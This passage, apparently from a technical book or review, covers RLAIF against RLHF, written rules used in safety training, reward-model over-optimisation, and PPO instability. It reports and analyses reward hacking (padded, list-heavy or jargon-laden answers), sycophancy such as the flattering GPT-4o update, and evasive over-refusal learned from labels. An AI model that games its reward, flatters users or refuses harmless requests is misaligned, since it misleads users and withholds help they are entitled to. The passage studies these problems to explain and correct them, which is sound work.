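Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, came much closer to isolating the effect of using AI labels instead of human ones. They had an AI relabel the pairs in three human-labelled datasets, then trained one reward model on each set of labels and one policy against each reward model. One dataset contained 92,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries. The other two were Anthropic's comparisons for helpful and harmless dialogue, with more than 40,000 training pairs each.

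The AI labeller was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model much bigger than the PaLM 2 Extra-Small models the researchers were training. They used short instructions for each task instead of a constitution, and had no rewriting stage. They trained the models with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Three human evaluators then rated each answer.

| | AI labels | Human labels | SFT model |
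|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | 88% | 76% | 64% |
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% | – |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% | – |
| Reward-model accuracy: summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% | – |
| Reward-model accuracy: helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% | – |
| Reward-model accuracy: harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% | – |

AI and human labels worked about equally well for summaries and helpful dialogue. When evaluators directly compared a model trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, they chose the first 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

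Part of the gain over the SFT model came from longer summaries, which people tend to prefer. Summaries averaged 164 characters with AI labels, 161 with human labels and 132 from the SFT model. After a statistical correction for length, the win rates for summaries fell to 59% with AI labels and 61% with human labels. Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but after the correction neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement.

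The gap in harmlessness is larger, and correcting for length widens it slightly, to 91% against 78%. But evaluators marked each reply only as harmless or harmful, so a model could score 100% by refusing everything, and the 88% might include some of the evasive replies that Anthropic had run into. The human labels may also have been unusually poor, because they came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. The result shows that an AI's labels can beat these human labels on harm, but not that they can beat careful human labels.

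#### Why a less accurate reward model did as well

The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate on all three tasks, by 2 to 8 percentage points. Accuracy means agreement with held-out human labels from the same dataset. The reward models trained on human labels therefore had an advantage, because they could learn those labellers' habits, including ones that the final evaluators didn't share.

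Another experiment in the paper suggests that this kind of accuracy is an unreliable guide. Lee and colleagues labelled the summaries using two prompts. The reward model trained on labels from a simple prompt was 77.9% accurate, while the one trained on labels from a detailed prompt with step-by-step reasoning was 74.2% accurate. Yet evaluators preferred the summaries from the summarization model trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time. The detailed prompt's labels had agreed with human judgments slightly more often, at 78.0% against 76.1%. The researchers note that this comparison covers only one pair of models.

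People labelling the same kind of summaries agree with one another about 73 to 77% of the time, so the AI's 78% agreement with human labels looks as good as a human's. This comparison slightly favours the AI, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human labeller was confident. On dialogue, where they didn't apply this filter, agreement with the best prompts was 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

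#### Smaller judges and no reward model

Label quality depended heavily on the size of the labelling model. Agreement with people on summaries fell from 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large to 73.8% for Small and 62.7% for Extra-Small. The order of the summaries often influenced the smallest model's choice. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, it chose the same position again 56% of the time, nearly always the second. PaLM 2 Large did this 18% of the time and usually favoured the first. To cancel the effect, the researchers had the model label every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

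Even so, labels from the smallest model were useful. Evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on them to the SFT model's 68% of the time, which is not significantly worse than the 71% with PaLM 2 Large's labels. A model can therefore improve by training on labels from a model no larger than itself.

Another version dropped the labels altogether. During reinforcement learning, the small model acted as a judge, scoring each new answer from 1 to 10, and the policy trained directly on those scores. This beat the SFT model 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. For dialogue, the judge was an exact copy of the policy at the start of training. The method needs no reward model that could go out of date as the policy changes, but the judge has to run throughout training.

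#### No gain from combining the labels

Combining human and AI labels did not improve summaries when Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both. The resulting model beat the SFT model 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone, and the difference isn't statistically significant. They did not test this on dialogue or try other combinations, such as adding a much larger number of AI labels or training on AI labels first and human labels afterwards.

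In the summary experiment, the AI judged a quality that people had already judged. In Constitutional AI, human and AI labels cover different qualities, and the reward model needs both kinds of label to learn about both qualities, so the experiment's result doesn't count against mixing them there.

These experiments also involved more human labelling than the phrase "AI labels" suggests. The researchers chose their prompts by comparing the AI's labels with human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task. They then collected about 18,000 human ratings to evaluate the results.

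### What an AI label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling one pair of summaries cost $0.06 with an AI and $0.67 with a person. The average prompt was 830 tokens long, and the AI wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. In September 2023, GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written, so labelling a pair once would cost just under $0.03. Labelling it in both orders doubles that. For the human price, they assumed that a worker would read 304 words at Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words.

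At these rates, labelling all 92,000 pairs of summaries would cost about $5,500 with an AI and $62,000 with people. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher pay of experts, which would raise the human figure. It also leaves out the work of setting up AI labelling, which matters more for a small dataset. It uses GPT-4's prices, although PaLM 2 made the labels.

AI labels have become cheaper since then. Lambert's 2026 estimate is less than a cent per label, which is at least a hundred times cheaper than a human label at $1. An AI judge could therefore be wrong very often and still be good value, as long as its mistakes were random. By the calculation used earlier for disagreement between labellers, a hundred labels from a judge that is right just over 53% of the time contain as much information as one label from a person who is right 84% of the time. However, buying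 more labels from the same judge won't correct a systematic bias, such as favouring whichever answer comes second.

### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI has also replaced some safety labels with written rules, using a different method that it described in 2024, called rule-based rewards. Developers break a policy into short statements about an answer, such as "the refusal contains a brief apology" or "the refusal lectures the user". A language model acts as a grader, judging how far each statement is true, and a formula turns its judgements into a score. Reinforcement learning uses this score together with one from an ordinary reward model. People still label a small set of answers, which developers use to tune the grader. Because the rules are specific, developers can control the style of a refusal more precisely than by asking which of two answers is less harmful.

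Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced later that year for its reasoning models, teaches the model the policy itself. A model first answers prompts that include the relevant safety policy, and writes reasoning that refers to it. A judge model, also given the policy, keeps the better examples. The model being trained learns from these with the policy removed from the prompt, so it has to recall the rules. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge with access to the policy provides the reward. The safety training needs no human-written answers, though people still write the policy.

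### How Anthropic uses its constitution now

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its constitution, a list of short principles, with a document of more than 80 pages that mostly explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) argue in *Claude's Constitution* that rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee and can teach a model the wrong lesson about itself. For example, if Claude always had to recommend professional help when someone raised an emotional topic, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Askell and colleagues keep a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases, and accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules.

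Askell and colleagues also write in the document that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that being too cautious is as real a risk as being harmful. A feedback model that followed this text would have reason to score the evasive refusals that Anthropic's early crowdworkers had rewarded lower.

Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude writes conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, produces answers that fit it, and ranks possible answers, all of which can be used to train later models. The rankings resemble the AI comparisons of 2022, but much of the other material contains no comparisons. Anthropic reports on its alignment blog that training on AI-written documents about the constitution, or on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved a model's alignment, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

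Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, studied a related method in which a model reads synthetic documents about its intended values between pretraining and alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had read different documents. This suggests that written principles can influence what a model learns from later examples, as well as which answers a judge prefers.

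Anthropic still uses human feedback. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, lists both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the model's training techniques, and data-labelling services and paid contractors among its data sources. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 said that paid workers still help to improve the models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". People therefore do at least some work on safety as well as on helpfulness. The cards give no numbers for this work, so an outsider can't calculate a current equivalent of the 57%.

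The balance between harmlessness and helpfulness also still varies between models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a high rate of harmless answers to harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

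## Why does a model learn to exploit its reward model?

A reward model is fairly accurate on answers like the ones people compared to train it, and less accurate on others. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake. Early in training, the answers usually improve as their scores rise, but later the scores often keep rising while the answers get worse. Reward hacking means that a policy raises its score without improving what the developers wanted to measure. Over-optimisation means that training continues past the point where true quality starts to fall.

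### Why the highest scores are often mistaken

Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary equally from answer to answer. If someone picks an answer at random, the error averages zero. If they pick the highest-scoring of a hundred answers, they will tend to get one with an error in its favour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of this effect. When quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the share of an above-average score that reflects real quality is

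variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

With equal variances, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only about 1 point better than average.

This effect makes the score exaggerate the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy changes, which can happen when a pattern in the training data stops holding. If longer answers were nearly always better in the labelled pairs, the reward model may learn that length is good, and it has no examples showing that several thousand words is too long. Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the error decision-dependent because optimisation changes the answers,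 and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate.

### Measuring the fall in quality

Measuring a policy's true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human comparisons. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this by replacing the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model originally built for InstructGPT. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and used the gold model to check whether the policy's answers had really improved.

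They optimised against the small reward model using PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs, and using best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n, they sampled n answers to a prompt from the policy and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This involves no training, but it still moves the distribution of answers away from the original model's, by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

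In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The original model's average score is zero. Roughly, α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the gain. (This β is unrelated to the one that sets the KL penalty.) Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

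In an invented best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is 0.8 at d = 1. It peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, falls back to 0.8 at d = 4, and reaches zero at d = 5, where selection has achieved nothing. The peak corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Reaching d = 4 would take about 24 million answers per prompt, so best-of-n is unlikely to go far past this peak in practice.

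Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, because each update builds on the last. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at a d of about 4.5, or a KL divergence of about 20. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how far the two methods have over-optimised.

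The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where it rises infinitely steeply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits DPO and related methods, even though they have no separate reward model.

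The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are messier. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model gave its highest score among 10 answers to "A sponge" (0.23), among 100 to a description of a tornado full of sharp debris (0.90), and among 30,000 to a pothole (0.95). The gold model gave the sponge 0.48, the tornado −0.34 and the pothole 0.55. Because the gold model also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge, the experiment measures how far the small models depart from the gold model rather than from good answers.

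### What more labels buy

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. With the policy and the number of labels held fixed, β fell steadily as the reward model grew, so the peak was higher and came at a larger d. In the best-of-n example above, halving β to 0.1 would move the peak from d = 2.5 to d = 5 and double its height to 2.5. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

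With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes over a small set of labels gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many labels did much better. Above 2,000, more labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple formula for the improvement.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a theory in which the greatest possible gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of labels. The number of labels limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 2M answers is on average no more than √(2 ln 2M) standard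 deviations above the mean, which grows very slowly with M.

They tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 labels. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line explained only 57%. A plain logarithm fit almost as well as the square root of one, so the exact shape is uncertain, but returns diminish quickly under either. Under the square-root formula, going from 10,000 labels to 100,000 adds about 12% less to the peak than going from 1,000 to 10,000, and at $1 per label it costs $90,000 instead of $9,000.

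The theory also suggests when to stop optimizing. The useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels justify increasing it by only about 2.3. This is a rough guide at best, because Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers instead of training a policy, and they used no human labels.

### Length, lists and flattery

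Making answers longer is the best-documented example of reward hacking. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of preference data. The labels came from people for WebGPT, users' upvotes for Stack Exchange, and an automatic method for RLCD, a set of conversations. Answers became longer in all three. They compared answers of similar length from before and after training to find out how much of the higher reward came from length.

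They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. An AI judge that simulates human preferences then compared the trained models with the SFT model.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
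| Win rate over SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, even though it ignored what the answers said. Part of the reason may be that the AI judge also favors long answers. That can't be the whole reason, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers on WebGPT gave longer text than length-only training did but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it added description instead.

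Other habits are harder to measure because features tend to occur together. An answer with a bulleted list may also be longer and better researched. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers, exaggerating one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The study tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. The rankings of four reward models differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs on average. The rate was over half for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for lists.

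A reward model can also favor more specific features of an answer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology.

Flattery is a form of sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with a false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a slight bias among labellers can become a strong one in the policy. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 20% of the SFT model's answers agree with it while the rest correct it. If labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula scores agreeing answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.41/β), where β here is the strength of the KL penalty. When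 β is 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of about 58, and the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 94%. When β is 1, the share rises only to 27%.

This calculation assumes that all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, and real training may stop well short of the ideal policy. The result also depends on how often the SFT model agreed with the user before training. If only 0.1% of its answers had agreed, the same training would raise the share to about 5%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation amplifies a bias already present in the reward but doesn't create it. In their experiments, the reward favoured agreement on a substantial number of prompts, and the size and direction of the gap predicted whether the policy became more sycophantic.

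### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

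OpenAI trains models like GPT-4o on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The 2025 GPT-4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

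The account is OpenAI's own early assessment. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. A thumbs-up also differs from a preference label because the user rates one answer without seeing another. Still, the explanation fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe.

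The tests before release missed the problem for a similar reason. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. But that trial relied partly on the same kind of approval that the model had learned to win, so it was a poor way to check whether approval had become a bad guide. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the user data was positive. It has since said that it will treat such problems as a reason to block a release, even when the test results look good.

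### How well do the remedies work?

#### A KL penalty or an earlier stop

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near answers that the reward model can score reliably. Gao and colleagues found that its effect was much like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, runs with a penalty scored higher on the small reward model than runs without one, but their gold scores were no better. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

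When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, the average WebGPT answer shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but the judge preferred the new model to the standard PPO model only 45% of the time. In their length-only runs on RLCD, removing the penalty lowered the win rate over the SFT model from 64% to 51% and lengthened the answers from 98 tokens to 163. A penalty therefore seems to help prevent the crudest forms of hacking, but a stronger one also reduces real improvement.

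Stopping training early works in principle, since answer quality peaks before it falls. But the peak is hard to find because the reward model's score keeps rising after it. The developer needs another measure, which usually means paying people to compare answers from several points in training.

#### Several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with reward models trained in successive rounds. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging did no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, averaging and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and by the fourth round came close to the best method in the study. Running several reward models takes more memory and computing throughout training, and averaging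 can't remove a mistake that all of them learned from the same labels.

#### Fresh labels

A developer can also label the new policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should rise by βd ln k. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, while going from three to four would add only 0.29βd. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers had not tested.

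Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of labelling, and in each round a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts. With one round of labels, the gold score dropped below zero at high KL divergences. After four rounds it stayed positive, and the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores had narrowed. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

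The best results came from training each new reward model on all the labels so far and restarting the policy from the SFT model. Part of that advantage comes from having more labels. But a reward model trained only on the latest round's labels also did much better than the first one, with the same number of prompts, so it matters which answers the labels cover. Restarting also mattered, because policies that continued from an over-optimised version generally failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Since the best method restarted every time, its results don't directly test the formula, which assumes that each round continues from the last.

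These experiments were small, with a policy of 410 million parameters and no human labellers, but they support Meta and Anthropic's practice of collecting comparisons of their latest models' answers.

#### Correcting one bias at a time

When developers know what the policy is exploiting, they can change the reward directly. Singhal and colleagues subtracted points for length, but on two of their three datasets the policy then failed to learn. They also balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer had an advantage. The reward model stopped favouring length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so length had apparently accounted for most of its accuracy above chance.

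Even a successful correction can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without a length penalty, repeating each run four times. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's average self-rated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither figure. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have missed the side effects.

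Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages the policy from hedging, and that reward models score unhedged answers well for sounding confident. They also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the correction removed the bias or moved it elsewhere. To find out, the developer has to optimise a policy against the new reward and look at several features of its answers. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough reported results to rule out a new bias, and that five had made answers worse in at least one setting.

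Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs that marked the answer with the exaggerated feature as worse. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models did about as well as before on a general benchmark. But the researchers didn't train a policy against the reward models, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend for testing them.

### Mistakes that more labels don't fix

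In the experiments with gold models, the labels are correct by definition, so all the over-optimisation comes from reward models that copy them imperfectly, and more labels reduce it. Gao and colleagues point out that in real training, people's choices also may not match what they want, a source of error their experiment leaves out. In an early OpenAI experiment, people judging a robot hand approved of behaviour that only looked like grasping a ball. A reward model that copied their judgements perfectly would still have rewarded that behaviour.

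The controlled pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues built help distinguish a reward model's errors from flaws in the human preferences it learns. Reward models preferred vague answers and jargon much more often than people did, so those preferences are errors of the reward model. They preferred lists, and flattery overall, about as often as people did, although they often disagreed with people about individual flattering answers. Where people like a list even when plain prose would serve them better, a reward model that favors the list has learned their preference correctly.

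More labels of the same kind may not remove every error of the first type either. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. They may have chosen it for other reasons, such as better content, since they didn't favour jargon in the controlled comparisons. But it is hard to separate the effects of these features by training a reward model only on ordinary pairs, and a larger sample would contain the same correlation. Separating them requires pairs in which jargon and the quality of the content vary independently.

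When the errors come from human judgement, collecting more labels can make things worse because the reward model learns the bias more reliably. In the example where 60% of labellers prefer agreement with a false belief, a small dataset might miss the preference by chance. A million labels would set the reward advantage for agreement at almost exactly 0.41, and the policy would exploit it. Reducing this kind of error means changing the question, the labellers or the reward. Anthropic had to change the question after its crowdworkers' choice of the less harmful reply taught a model to be evasive.

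Shapira and colleagues propose adding a penalty on agreement to the reward. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps the trained policy from being more sycophantic than the model it started from. The policy otherwise stays as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF result. To apply the penalty, a developer needs to detect when an answer endorses a user's false belief, which requires knowing that the belief is false. The penalty also does not remove any sycophancy the starting model already had.

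## How unstable is the reinforcement-learning step?

Reinforcement learning can fail even when the reward is right, because the policy may never raise its score, or may raise it for a while and then collapse. This differs from reward hacking, where the policy succeeds in raising a faulty score. PPO is known for collapsing. Many collapses come from its value model, and others from settings that work on one task but ruin training on another. The original Constitutional AI method uses the same reinforcement learning as RLHF, so it has the same problem, while DPO has no reinforcement-learning step.

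### What PPO does with each batch

PPO can require four models in memory at once, as Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to Basics*: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The value model, or critic, reads a partly written answer and predicts the reward the finished answer will get. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), so four would take up 560 gigabytes. Training the policy and the value model requires additional memory. Developers can save some memory by using a smaller reward model, or by letting the policy and value model share most of their layers.

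The reward model's score for an answer is applied only at the last token. Each earlier token receives only its own KL penalty, so PPO needs another way to estimate how much each token contributed to the score.

PPO uses the value model to calculate each token's advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than the value model predicted at that point. Suppose the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa scores 1.5, and the value model predicted 1.0 just before the name and 1.4 just after it. The name has an advantage of 0.5 and the tokens after it have an advantage of about 0.1, so PPO raises the probability of the name most.

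PPO usually makes several updates from one batch, so it divides each token's new probability by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and clips this ratio, typically at 0.8 and 1.2. If a good token started at 10%, raising it past 12% on that batch doesn't improve PPO's objective any further. But the limit resets with every batch, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that clipping doesn't bound the KL divergence.

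| Part | What can go wrong | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A length limit cuts answers off | A growing share of unfinished answers |
| Reward model | The policy finds answers that it scores too highly | Reward rises while people like the answers less |
| Value model | Its predictions are biased or noisy | Its loss jumps, and answers may get shorter |
| Clipped update | Steps are too large or too noisy | A spike in the gradient, then a fall in reward |
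| KL penalty | It is too weak to keep the policy near the reference model | KL divergence climbs, and answers become more alike |

### Is the reward going up or down?

The symptoms of instability and reward hacking overlap, and researchers don't always separate the two. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes a plain PPO run in which the training loss settled smoothly and the reward rose, but people and GPT-4 didn't find the answers any better. The answers had become longer and more uniform, and the policy had moved far from the reference model. The paper calls this "pattern collapse" and discusses it as a form of instability, but it was reward hacking in the sense used here because the reward kept rising.

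*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports a collapse in which models suddenly refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence, and the reward dropped. The value model's loss rose sharply before or during the collapse.

A faulty reward model and unstable training need different remedies. New labels can correct the reward model, but they won't stabilize training. If the reward is faulty, more stable training may only help the policy exploit it sooner.

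The KL penalty may help with both, although the evidence is mixed. In *Secrets of RLHF*, a penalty with a weight of 0.05 was critical for keeping longer runs stable. Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001 and seen little effect.

### Why long answers make the value model worse

PPO estimates advantages using a setting called λ, between 0 and 1. At 1, it uses the actual final reward, as in the Ramaphosa example. At lower values, it relies more on the value model's predictions over the next few tokens, which makes the estimates less noisy but adds the value model's errors. At the common setting of 0.95, the weight on the final reward falls to about half at 14 tokens before the end, 0.6% at 100 tokens, and practically zero at 1,000. If the value model trains with the same setting, it learns about the start of a long answer almost entirely from its own predictions.

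*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes this instability in a model trained at ByteDance on competition mathematics. A program checked the final answers, so there was no reward model to exploit, but the model's accuracy still fell soon after training began, and its answers became much shorter.

They blame the common practice of starting the value model as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Used as a value model, it predicts a higher reward as the answer gets longer, so early tokens seem to raise the expected reward just because more tokens follow them. PPO then favours early tokens over later ones, and the answers get shorter.

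Yuan and colleagues first trained the value model on answers from a fixed policy, then set λ to 1 for the value model but kept it lower for the policy. Together these changes raised the score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 5.6 to 49.0. The value model's starting point seems to matter less in ordinary dialogue, where answers are shorter. *Secrets of RLHF* found that starting the value model from a reward model or from an SFT model gave similar results, though training the value model beforehand made the run steadier.

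Leaving out answers that hit the length limit can also make training fail. Developers often do this because the reward for half an answer is misleading. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, tried this for both the policy and the value model on coding problems. The value model then learned to predict the reward of answers that finish, and the policy had no direct incentive to finish. The average reward of completed answers rose while the share of cut-off answers approached 100%, so a developer who watched only completed answers would have thought the run was going well.

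Leaving the cut-off answers out of only the policy's updates worked better, but two of three such runs still collapsed. None of three runs collapsed when Zhou and colleagues also gave less weight to prompts with highly variable rewards and updated the value model in smaller batches. Every other version of PPO they compared with this method on coding, mathematics and search collapsed on at least one of those tasks. Three runs is a small sample, and the models had only 9 billion parameters.

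### How a badly tuned run can discredit the method

By 2024, DPO was doing well on academic benchmarks where PPO did poorly. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested whether PPO's settings were part of the reason. They trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on APPS, a set of programming problems, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data. They added three changes to baseline PPO, one after another. The APPS columns give the share of problems the model solved in five attempts.

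| | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Dialogue reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Baseline PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| + larger batch | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| + slowly updated reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

Baseline PPO cut the score on introductory problems by more than half. A program received 10 points if it passed every test and nothing otherwise, so the policy had no learned reward to hack. The drop was an optimisation failure caused by the settings.

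Advantage normalisation subtracts the average advantage and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps updates similar in size across batches. It undid nearly all of the damage on introductory problems. The baseline used batches of 64 answers, while Xu and colleagues use 512 by default. A larger batch averages out more of the noise, but *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* found training unstable at batch sizes of both 128 and 2,048.

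The last change lets the reference model slowly follow the policy, so the KL penalty ties the policy less closely to the SFT model. This seems safe when tests supply the reward, but it could make reward hacking easier with a learned reward model. The change added almost nothing on dialogue.

A developer who tried only the baseline on APPS would have concluded that reinforcement learning ruins coding models, even though the same baseline looked fine on the dialogue data. The best and worst settings differed by 26 percentage points on the introductory APPS problems, so a study that finds RLHF worse than another method also has to show that its PPO was well tuned.

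### Removing the value model

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that most of PPO's machinery is unnecessary in RLHF. Researchers designed PPO for untrained models, whose updates can be large and erratic, but a language model that has gone through SFT already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. In their experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off slightly improved the results. The reward was also highest with λ at 1, where PPO relies least on the value model's predictions.

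They went back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that treats the whole answer as a single choice. It raises or lowers the answer's probability according to

reward − baseline

where the reward includes the KL penalty and the baseline is a typical reward, here the average over training so far. This removes the value model, the separate credit for each token, and the clipping.

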